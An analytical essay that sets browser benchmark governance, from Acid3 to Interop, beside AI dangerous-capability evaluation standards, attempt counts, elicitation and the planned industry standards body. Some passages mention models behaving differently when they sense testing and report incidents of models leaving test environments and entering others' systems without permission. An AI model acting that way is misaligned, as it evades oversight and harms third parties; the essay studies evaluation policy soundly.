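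The scores made the browsers look worse than they were. WebKit's *The Acid 3 Test* explains that a browser had to pass a whole set of checks to earn each point. Suppose each point depends on ten independent checks and a browser passes 90% of all checks. It would earn 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the points. Scoring each check separately would give the same browser 90%.

### Fixing only what the test checks

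Hickson hadn't expected any browser to pass Acid3 before August 2008. *Acid3 Passed in 23 Days!* (Blessing, 2008) reports that WebKit and Opera both announced scores of 100 on 26 March, 23 days after the test's launch. In the comments on that article, David Storey of Opera admitted that neither had yet met the test's separate requirement for smooth performance.

Eric Meyer (2008), in *Acid Redux*, complained that WebKit had built just enough of SMIL, a language for animating drawings, to get its points on the Acid test. He put its pass rate on proper SMIL tests at around 2%. Storey, a competitor, called the feature "currently unusable except to pass the test". Another commenter thought WebKit had simply switched the feature on before it was finished.

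The complaint was fair about animation but not about everything in Acid3. WebKit also added all the remaining CSS3 selectors, the patterns that choose which parts of a page a style applies to, and changed how it read HTML to follow the new specification more closely. Web authors could use both. Baron had doubts about the test but agreed that many of the fixes were worth making.

Mozilla declined to pursue the last three points on the Acid3 test. *Mythbusting*, a blog post about why Firefox 4 scored 97, quotes the Mozilla engineer Boris Zbarsky on the missing points, which were for SVG Fonts, a way of defining typefaces as drawings. He said Opera and WebKit had built a small subset, "basically just enough to pass Acid3", and that Firefox's existing fonts already met the needs of authors and readers.

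In September 2011 Hickson and Lie removed the disputed parts of Acid3. Hickson explained that specification writers might simplify or drop several of the features, including SVG Fonts, and that the test shouldn't hold them back (quoted in van Kesteren, 2011, *Acid3 2011 Update*). Firefox 4 then scored 100 without any change to its code. Mozilla's refusal to implement SVG Fonts probably helped make them a candidate for removal, so the implementation veto could affect a test that outsiders published. But Hickson announced what he had removed and why, so anyone who disagreed could argue with him.

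Meyer wanted a thorough set of tests for each specification instead of a selection of difficult tests drawn from many specifications. Browser makers would then have less opportunity to build only the parts that were tested. But writing thorough tests takes far more work than writing a single test page, and most of the people able to do it worked for browser makers.

### The companies' own speed tests

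JavaScript is the main language for programs that run inside web pages. Each browser engine includes a component that runs it, and by 2007 companies were competing to make that component faster. They also wrote the tests:

| Test | Publisher and date | How the company chose the contents |
|---|---|---|
| SunSpider | Apple's WebKit team, December 2007 | Code from around the web, including older speed tests |
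| Kraken | Mozilla, September 2010 | Tasks that people found too slow to do in a browser |
| Octane | Google, August 2012 | Google's earlier tests plus five from well-known web applications and libraries |

Apple didn't use SunSpider to advertise Safari at first. WebKit's *Announcing SunSpider 0.9* gave no comparison with rivals and admitted that the current Safari wasn't the fastest browser the team had tried. But the team had designed the test partly as a list of things its own engine should do better. WebKit's *Announcing SunSpider 1.0* reported that the test's running time had fallen from 9,206 milliseconds in Safari 3 to about 250 in Safari 6, although some of that improvement came from using a newer computer.

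Each company thought its own test was more realistic. In *Release the Kraken*, Sayre claimed that Mozilla's Kraken was more realistic than Apple's and Google's tests, and reported that Firefox 4 ran it more than 2.5 times as fast as Firefox 3.6. The following May, Google's Belshe (2011) objected in *Updating JavaScript Benchmarks for Modern Browsers* that many tests in Apple's SunSpider now finished in a few milliseconds, too little time to tell fast engines apart. When he ran each test 50 times in a row, the results began to reflect what he called "Chrome's true performance", more than 30% faster overall.

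The number of times a test runs the same code can decide which engine wins. Suppose engine A starts at once and takes 4 milliseconds per run, while engine B takes 10 milliseconds to prepare the code and then 2 per run. For one run, A takes 4 milliseconds and B takes 12. For 50 runs, A takes 200 and B takes 110. A single run suits pages with short scripts and 50 runs suit long-running applications, so each engine's maker could honestly defend the number that favors it. Readers who saw only the final score wouldn't know that someone had chosen the number of runs.

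### Why Google retired Octane

Google stopped recommending the Octane test in 2017. *Retiring Octane*, by the developers of Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, credits the test with several years of real improvement. By 2015, though, most engines had made the changes that Octane rewarded, and further gains did little for ordinary pages. When the developers compared Octane with sites such as Facebook and Wikipedia, they found it left out much of the work of loading a page.

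Some changes that raised an engine's Octane score made real programs worse. Engines scored higher if they copied small functions into the places that used them, which saves time on each call. But engines that tuned this technique for Octane used more memory and took longer to prepare code. Engines also seemed to score lower if they put off reading code until a page needed it, although the delay helps most sites load faster.

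A program in the Octane test compared two objects in a way that made no sense. An engine that exploited this mistake could gain about 15% on the score with no benefit to real pages.

This is good evidence of overfitting, because Google was criticising its own test and its engineers could see exactly what each change did. They also found similar problems in two other speed tests, JetStream and Mozilla's Kraken. Still, scores had levelled off across most engines by then, so Google gave up little by retiring Octane. A company whose browser was well ahead on its own test would have found it harder to withdraw that test.

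### Speedometer and its rules

Speedometer measures how quickly a browser responds when someone uses a web application. Apple's WebKit team released it in 2014 and updated it with Google's Chrome team in 2018. Version 3 followed in March 2024. According to *Announcing Speedometer 3.0* (2024), written by contributors from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, it was the first major browser speed test that the developers of all three main engines produced together.

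The rules for Speedometer give a say to three "browser projects", the engines behind Chrome, Firefox and Safari. How many of them must approve a change depends on how much it matters:

| Change | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Comments in the code, unofficial tests | One reviewer from any of the three, other than the author |
| Non-trivial | Official tests, bug fixes | Two of the three, with the other not "strongly opposed" within ten working days |
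| Major | A new version, new rules, a new participant | All three |

Microsoft contributes but has no separate vote, since Edge uses Chrome's engine. Page authors have none either, although they can propose changes.

The choice of contents has a measurable effect on the score. Speedometer 3 has 20 workloads, or sample tasks. By WebKit's *Speedometer 3.0*, the score is inversely proportional to the geometric mean of the times they take:

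score ∝ 1 / (t₁ × t₂ × … × t₂₀)^(1/20)

If a browser halves its time on *m* of the 20 workloads, its score rises by a factor of 2^(*m*/20), however long those workloads took before. Twelve of them are versions of a to-do list, so halving the time on those raises the score by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 52%. Only two imitate news sites, and halving the time on both raises it by about 7%. A company whose browser is slow on news sites would therefore rather argue about how many of them to include than about how to time them.

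The group chose the JavaScript frameworks (ready-made code for building applications) for the to-do lists using data on their use on websites and downloads by developers. This limits favouritism but still requires judgement. AngularJS ranked above Svelte in use on websites and below it in downloads. The group included Svelte and left out AngularJS, perhaps for a good reason such as AngularJS's age, but the data alone didn't decide the choice.

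Apple has since moved its graphics test to the same kind of rules, as WebKit's *MotionMark Moves to Open Governance* describes, and JetStream 3 adopted them for its release in March 2026. Google's *JetStream 3* explains that the group added a workload only when everyone agreed it was valuable and representative. It also describes an old test that had rewarded much the same harmful copying of functions as Octane had. The group removed that test, according to *Announcing JetStream 3.0* (2026), and reduced the weight of what remained of SunSpider. But the previous major version of JetStream dated from 2019, and a consensus rule lets one reluctant company delay a repair.

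### Web-platform-tests and Interop

Web-platform-tests is a shared, open collection of automated tests that check whether browsers follow web standards. It is much closer to what Meyer asked for in 2008 than the Acid tests were. But it is too large to be a list of priorities, so each year a project called Interop picks some features for browser makers to work on and publishes the browsers' pass rates on the relevant tests.

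Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a company that does contract work on browser engines, run the project. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) describes the selection:

1. People propose features. Each needs a reasonably stable standard and good coverage in web-platform-tests.
2. The companies weigh what web developers want, judging by surveys and bug reports, against the work they can afford.
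3. They agree on a list of "focus areas" and track each browser's pass rate through the year.

Under the team's charter, a decision needs support from at least two of the organisations and no opposition, so any one of them can block a proposal. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that some worthy proposals don't get through.

Mozilla reported that Firefox's Interop score rose from 46 to 99 during 2025. That is a large practical gain for web developers, who can now use the tested features without worrying about Firefox. But the participating companies choose the focus areas with their own budgets in mind, so the score mostly measures whether they finished the work they had agreed to do, not how much of the web Firefox handles correctly.

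### The JPEG XL proposal

JPEG XL is an image format that can show a rough version of a picture while the rest loads and loses little quality when people save the same image repeatedly. It was the most requested feature for Interop 2024, according to TechSpot's *Google is once again accused of snubbing the JPEG XL image format*, but the Interop team turned it down. Hoizey (2024), in *JPEG XL has not been selected for Interop 2024*, called the decision "really frustrating" given how much support the proposal had.

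The team said its members hadn't agreed, and that this wasn't "a comment on the technology as a whole". It didn't say who had objected. Many people blamed Google, which had already dropped experimental support for the format from Chrome. They were probably right, but the public could read only the proposal, the comments and the result, not the discussion behind the decision.

A veto makes some sense in a voluntary project. If Google had no intention of building JPEG XL, a vote to include it wouldn't have put the format into Chrome, but it would have made the refusal visible. According to WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026*, four new features together account for 20% of the Interop 2026 score, or about 5% each. If JPEG XL had carried a similar weight, a browser without it could have scored no more than about 95, and the public dashboard would have shown the gap all year.

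Google reversed its position on JPEG XL in Chrome in 2025. In *Google unkills JPEG XL?*, Sagrista expected support in the most popular engine to be crucial to the format's success. Google's earlier rejection therefore delayed shared work on the format but didn't end its chances.

### Tests that nobody includes

Each arrangement deals with some of these problems better than others:

| Who decides | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
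|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | A company setting its own questions | Features built only to pass; obscure questions |
| Each company alone | A rival blocking a useful test | Favouring oneself; overfitting |
| Rivals together | Favouring one engine | Overfitting between updates; leaving out shared weaknesses |
| Rivals choosing from open tests | Secret or badly written questions; irrelevance, if they follow the surveys | Blocking a feature without explanation |

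Outsiders can find a bad test more easily than a missing one. Anyone could have run Octane, examined its code and discovered the faulty comparison. A missing test has no code to examine, and a browser that would have done badly on it looks as good as one that would have done well.

Joint control makes such omissions more likely in one respect. If Apple is slow at one task and Google at another, they can agree to leave out both tasks, much as Netscape and Microsoft reportedly did with blink and marquee. Both scores improve, and the test still looks balanced because neither company has gained on the other. There is no evidence that this has happened with Speedometer or Interop. But with only three main engines, the companies wouldn't even need an explicit agreement, since each could object to the tests it disliked.

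Interop requires proposed features to have existing tests, so a feature that nobody has written good tests for is left out without any company having to oppose it. The team tries to address this with "investigation areas". Igalia's *Interop 2026 Focus Areas Announced* describes these as areas where members work on missing tests or testing tools so that a proposal can qualify in a later year. However, the same companies choose the investigation areas.

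People noticed the omission of JPEG XL because they could compare Interop's choices with a public list of requests. Developer surveys provide another such list, and web.dev's *Interop 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 focus areas include several of the main problems developers raised in them. These lists let outsiders see which popular requests are missing and ask why, though a company can still block a test. They help less with problems that few developers encounter, such as a fault that affects only screen reader users, because a test for it may never get enough requests for anyone to notice that it's missing.

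## How does an AI evaluation standard differ from HTML?

HTML lets rival companies' products work together, whereas an AI evaluation standard is used to grade the products of companies that may help write it. Browser makers all gained from a usable HTML standard, but AI developers could all gain from a weak test, and the people it failed to protect might not find out until something went wrong. The HTML precedent therefore probably makes it look safer than it is to let companies write AI evaluation standards. It is a better guide to practical problems, such as keeping a standard up to date and getting anyone to follow it.

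### What rivals gain by agreeing

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the choice of a compatibility standard as a coordination game. Two companies each prefer their own design. If each keeps its own, each gets a payoff of B. If they settle on one design, each gets C, and the company whose design wins gets an extra D. If C is greater than B, even the loser does better by agreeing. The companies may fight hard over D, but both want a standard, and so do the people who write and read web pages.

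An AI model works just as well if its rivals take a different test. But a bad result may force any developer to delay a release or pay for more safeguards. If developers agree on an easier test, each of them saves money and no one who made the agreement loses. Netscape and Microsoft also both gained by dropping the blink and marquee tags, but most readers were glad to see those tags go.

Browser speed tests also grade products, but competition helped there because each company wanted a higher score than its rivals. Google therefore had good reason to point out the flaws in Apple's test. A test for dangerous abilities usually has a warning threshold instead, and every developer can stay below it at once, so developers have less incentive to expose a lenient test. A developer whose model is far below the threshold still has some incentive, because it loses little from a strict test and may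 gain if the test delays the market leader. Developers are most likely to agree on a lenient test when their models are about equally capable.

### Failures that nobody sees

Page authors can see when a browser displays a table incorrectly by opening the page in it, but readers of an AI evaluation report can't tell from the report whether the evaluation missed a dangerous ability or correctly found none.

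A clean result, meaning that the test didn't find a dangerous ability, is stronger evidence if the test usually finds that ability in models that have it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) says that to measure how often it does, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model that they already know has the ability. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of having the ability, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test finds the ability in 99% of models that have it, a clean result cuts the chance from 50% to about 1%. If it finds the ability in only 60% of them, the chance falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the new model behaves differently when it infers that someone is testing it.

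A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how a weakness in an evaluation standard can stay hidden. AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Evaluators limit how much computing a model may use on a task, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack until its budget reached at least 30 million tokens. A standard with a limit of 20 million would have cleared every model the institute tried, and the scores alone wouldn't have shown that the limit was the reason.

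Outsiders can find this kind of fault by repeating a test with more effort, as AISI did, but only if they have access to the model and can pay for the computing.

### Who gets hurt

Bad HTML mostly wasted people's time, though it harmed blind readers much more. The people it affected were using the web, so they knew something was wrong, and some could switch browsers or complain to the W3C's mailing list. But a patient whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model involved. She can't protect herself by choosing a different product, and the developer doesn't lose her as a customer.

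Mistakes in HTML were also fairly easy to correct. HTML 4.0 added features for disabled readers less than a year after HTML 3.2 became a Recommendation. By contrast, harm from serious AI risks may spread faster than anyone can respond and may be impossible to reverse, according to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out one way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with EU law.

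This is a strong reason to give people outside the companies more say than web users had in 1996. But it also makes full openness riskier. Anyone could read HTML's specification without making it less useful, whereas a model that has trained on a test's published questions may score higher than it deserves. A detailed test of how to make a pathogen might also help someone make one. An evaluation standard therefore can't copy the IETF's practice of doing everything in public, and some outsiders will have to check material that others never see.

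### Refusing to build and refusing access

A browser maker can veto an HTML feature by not building it. An AI developer can instead withhold the help that an outside tester needs to run a thorough test. For instance, the public version of a model may refuse dangerous requests, so the tester may need a version without those safeguards.

A browser maker's refusal could annoy its own users, who might find that pages didn't work. A developer that refuses access still has a working product, and its customers may not notice, so in this respect it risks less by using its veto.

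However, governments can limit it. Companies that sign the EU code commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Companies must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

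These exceptions leave the developer a lot of discretion, since it is the first to judge what access is appropriate and which evaluators are qualified. But the EU's AI Act also constrains developers, because it has allowed the European Commission to request access to models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By contrast, neither the IETF nor the W3C could compel browser makers to do anything.

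### What AI standards share with HTML

The people who know most about testing AI models often work for the companies that build them, and even public bodies draw on their knowledge. The US standards agency NIST published draft testing guidance in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft partly reflects NIST's experience of evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. A standards body that excluded these companies' experts would have the same trouble as a W3C without browser engineers.

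AI also changes faster than committees work, and by a wider margin than HTML did. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can reliably complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The IETF took about 16 months over HTML 2.0. If a committee took that long over an AI standard and the trend continued, models would by the end be handling tasks about ten times as long (2^(16/4.7)) as when it started.

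Tests go out of date too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report on a new model, described four tests of whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI was considering retiring two of them because models might be scoring too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It was already replacing two of its three tests for more advanced biological design. A standard that named particular tests would need frequent revision, and AI developers would usually be the first to know which tests had stopped working.

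An evaluation standard is as useless as an HTML standard if nobody follows it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared what eight developers reported about elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, with what the EU code asks for. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported elicitation methods, but found no mention of any by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Those five may have done work that they didn't report. Still, a strict standard that only the first three followed would miss a large part of the industry.

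### How the number of attempts decides a result

In the invented test of breaking into a network, allowing ten attempts instead of one was enough to take a model over the alarm line. In general, a model that succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each independent attempt fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

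Evaluators call a score of this kind pass@k. Take a model with *p* = 0.05, and a standard that requires the developer to act if the chance of at least one success exceeds 50%:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Must the developer act? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | No |
| 5 | 23% | No |
| 10 | 40% | No |
| 13 | 49% | No |
| 14 | 51% | Yes |
| 50 | 92% | Yes |
| 100 | 99.4% | Yes |

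The model is the same in every row. A committee could debate at length whether the alarm line should be 40% or 50%, then unintentionally settle the question by choosing the number of attempts.

Developers use quite different numbers of attempts. In the reports that the Future of Life Institute compared, Anthropic gave results for five attempts on some virology questions, OpenAI for 12 on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind for between 10 and 50 on cybersecurity tests. With *p* = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five attempts, 46% in 12 and 92% in 50. The differences show that there was no common practice for a standard to record. They aren't evidence that any company was lenient, because the tests and models were different and none of the companies used this invented alarm line.

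The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. That can be badly wrong when evaluators average over many tasks. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program operates without seeing its source code, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first try and 68.7% within four tries, according to the OpenAI figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The formula would have predicted 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, within four tries. Most likely, some tasks were easy for the model and others were almost impossible, so repeating the hard ones didn't help much. In an extreme case, a model that always solves five tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest scores 5% however often it tries.

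The error can also go the other way. A human attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. So it is safer for a standard to require repeated attempts at each task than to calculate the result from an average.

The result also depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That is a 20% success rate if the standard uses the average, a failure if it requires success in most attempts, and a success if it requires only one. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the average well, because two successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

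Companies that test models for developers use more than one of these measures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59% for one set of hacking tasks, but for another set it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 "at least once". Both measures are reasonable, but a reader can't compare the two results.

Scoring rules can matter just as much. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and an alarm threshold of 80%, based on the answers experts most often gave. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused to answer many questions or had deliberately answered only in part. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the model gained 16 correct answers and its score rose to 90.00%, above the threshold.

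### What published guidance requires

The most detailed public advice comes from NAAIMES, a network of testing bodies from ten governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) says that the number of attempts affects pass@k results. It advises evaluators to combine attempts in a way that fits what they want to measure, and to document their choice. It suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk, but doesn't set a number of attempts.

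The guidance is more specific about elicitation. Evaluators should try prompts and settings on one set of questions and keep another set, typically 20–30% of the total, for the final score. Otherwise they may tune their methods to the questions used for scoring and overstate what the model can do. They should also record every setting they tried and whether the model's safeguards were on.

The EU code doesn't set a number of attempts either. It requires evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might realistically misuse the model. This is sensible, because the right number depends on the threat. A criminal who can rehearse on a copy of a company's network may get thousands of attempts, whereas one who has to attack the real network may alert its defenders on the first. A developer can therefore argue honestly for a low number on engineering grounds, and outsiders will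 struggle to tell that argument from a self-interested one. Farrell and Simcoe observe that people grow more sceptical of a company's claims about its own design when performance is hard to measure.

Developers don't always make the argument in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy only half marks on this point. The policy listed elicitation techniques such as fine-tuning (further training) and giving the model tools, but it didn't show that these matched what a real attacker would try.

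The EU code's definitions also give developers some influence. The code defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most capable models as the best way to assess risk. This is much like a descriptive standard, because if all the leading developers stop at ten attempts, ten becomes best practice. The code guards against this by requiring elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. But someone still has to decide what the state of the art is, and the developers know the most about it.

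OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability has a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

### Why developers might want strict tests

Developers have reasons to want strict tests, and some of their recent behaviour fits this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI later put Astra in its Critical category and tightened its safeguards. It also counted refusals in the way that made the model look more dangerous, and warned that its results were only a lower bound on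 the model's abilities. A company that cared only about passing its own tests would have done none of this. But a high hacking score also shows customers how capable a model is, and OpenAI released Astra within a month.

Legal liability is one reason for a developer to want a strict test, since finding a danger early could save it from paying for an accident. But the developer will count only the damage it might actually have to pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stricter test costs a developer $100 million in delays and cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The test prevents $500 million of damage on average, far more than it costs. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, however, the test saves it only $50 million on average, and it will prefer a weaker one. Liability may also make developers want an official test mainly as evidence that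 they took reasonable care, and an easy test provides that evidence more cheaply if the courts accept it.

Fear of reckless rivals is a better reason. A developer that spends two months on testing falls behind one that spends two days, so a careful company should want a strict standard that binds everyone. An accident at one company could also lead to public anger and new laws that affect them all. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight. It would be odd for companies that wanted only lenient rules to ask for that.

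This argument works only if the reckless companies have to take part. A voluntary standard might bind only the three developers that already report their elicitation methods, and not the other five. The careful companies would then again have a reason to keep the tests cheap. Large developers may also like strict rules partly because smaller rivals can't easily afford to follow them. The EU code takes this into account by letting smaller companies ask the EU's AI Office for help.

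The third reason is public trust. The Straits Times linked the plan for a standards body to rising fears about AI and pressure to make it safer. If customers and governments stop believing developers' assurances, companies benefit from passing a test known to be strict. But a test's reputation depends on what people can see. Most people can understand an alarm line and a promise to delay a dangerous model, while very few will ask how many attempts or tokens the model was allowed. A developer could sincerely want the public to trust its tests, support a strict alarm line, and still argue for 10 attempts instead of 14.

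## What standards body are the AI developers planning?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set standards for testing frontier models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. OpenAI has confirmed that the three are working on a standards body, but most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters in September 2026, and the companies don't appear to have launched anything by early December. Six companies, including these three, have told the White House that each will hire its own auditor by the end of December and have its own minimum standards by the end of January. The founders may therefore make many of the choices the Authority is supposed to guide before it opens.

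### How the plan began

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to an AFP story in Digital Journal, he proposed a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and answers to a federal agency. By July 2026 some policy researchers expected the government to take part. Three of them wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the Trump administration "could soon converge" on a regulator of this kind.

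The three companies wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. The industry was divided too. Hadas Gold (2026) wrote on 14 September, in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. His advice may have contributed to the order's failure, but Stan mentions only the lack of support.

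The companies kept their talks private at first. The talks began before Amodei publicly called for cooperation on testing and auditing, according to The Information. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, and nine days later The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without the government.

| Detail | Who says so |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI, publicly |
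| The name, the launch date and the absence of government oversight | People familiar with the plan, speaking to The Information |
| Standards for testing, incidents and auditors | Later press reports, relayed by Stan |
| Powers of enforcement | Nobody yet |

Even what has been confirmed is fairly vague. The Straits Times reports that the companies are "working on" a body, while CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are "considering" one.

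Without federal oversight, the Authority would resemble the W3C more than FINRA. Federal law backs FINRA's rules, so US brokers have to follow them. An AI developer could ignore the Authority's rules, as browser makers could ignore the W3C's, and the only penalty would be any disapproval from customers, investors and the press.

The companies may regard a private body as a stopgap. They asked for federal oversight first, and at the UN Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards. The day before, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI. But a private body that seems to work could make a law look less urgent. Bill Gates said around the same time that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

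### What the Authority would do

Setting standards for pre-release tests could cover the method, elicitation and reporting, which make up most of an evaluation standard. Certifying auditors would cover testers' qualifications. The reports don't mention an action threshold. Without one, the rules would allow a developer to run the required test, publish an alarming score and release the model anyway.

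A common standard may help most with incident reporting. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic recently disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

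A shared definition would make such reports comparable. Suppose two companies each have ten cases in which a model reaches the internet during a test, and in two of them it enters someone else's system. If one company reports all ten and the other reports only the two break-ins, the more candid company looks five times as dangerous. Both would benefit from a common rule, much as browser makers benefited from a common way to embed video. But they would benefit most from a rule that counted only the break-ins, because then neither would have to report the other eight cases. Those near misses might warn others of a weakness before it does harm.

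In October, a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents to it as well, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the Authority and the task force define an incident differently, a company might have to report a case to one but not the other.

### What the companies haven't settled

It isn't clear whether the Authority would test models itself or only write rules for others to apply. Writing rules would require only a small staff and no access to unreleased models. To run tests, the Authority would need a great deal of computing power, secure premises and experts, many of whom work for the companies it would be testing. But it would see the results first-hand and could keep dangerous test questions to itself.

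It is also unclear how a private tester would fit with the US government's own testing centre. In *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”*, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026) said it was unresolved how the body would divide work with government and whether the wider industry would recognise it.

Membership is a related problem, because the Authority will need to define the frontier models its rules cover. A fixed definition, such as a certain amount of computing used in training, goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing. A relative definition can drop older models even though they are as capable as ever. Suppose the Authority covers any model that can handle hacking tasks at least half as long as the best model can. If that length keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, today's best model will no longer be covered after just under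 five months.

Developers of open-weight models are harder to fit in. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or alter the model. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can add a safeguard after release or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither to their copies and may never hear about incidents involving them.

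There is therefore a good case for testing open-weight models more strictly before release, with their safeguards removed as a user might do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so such a rule would also burden them less than some of their rivals. Outsiders could find it hard to tell which reason had persuaded the companies, and both could have.

### The White House Accord

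On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. As Mascellino summarises the two-page text, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

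1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop the model from entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

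The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Authority would do something similar, but Mascellino mentions no self-regulatory organisation in the summary. The six signatories include Meta, whose chief executive had reportedly opposed one.

Zuckerberg could support the accord more easily than the Authority because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own arrangements. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". That describes the Authority better than the accord, because none of the accord's four commitments gives one company, such as Google, the right to inspect the controls of another, such as OpenAI.

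Trump called the commitments "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing them and described the accord as a stopgap while Congress remained deadlocked. He also cites Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, was more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions unanswered.

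The accord set no dates. The task force that oversees it adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

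| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce its plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", and the timetable is voluntary too. But the dates make it easier to see when a company has broken its promise, because on 1 January anyone will be able to ask a company for its auditor's name.

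The January standards are internal to each company, so there could be six different sets. One company might require 50 attempts at each dangerous task and another five, and both would meet the deadline. Auditors also don't have to finish by any set date, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because each company hires its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later assess its own work. If the auditor doesn't help, the company can write them knowing who will apply them.

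### Who picks and pays the auditor

Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, and presumably pays the bill. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord doesn't name any auditors, and the December timetable doesn't give the White House a say in the choice.

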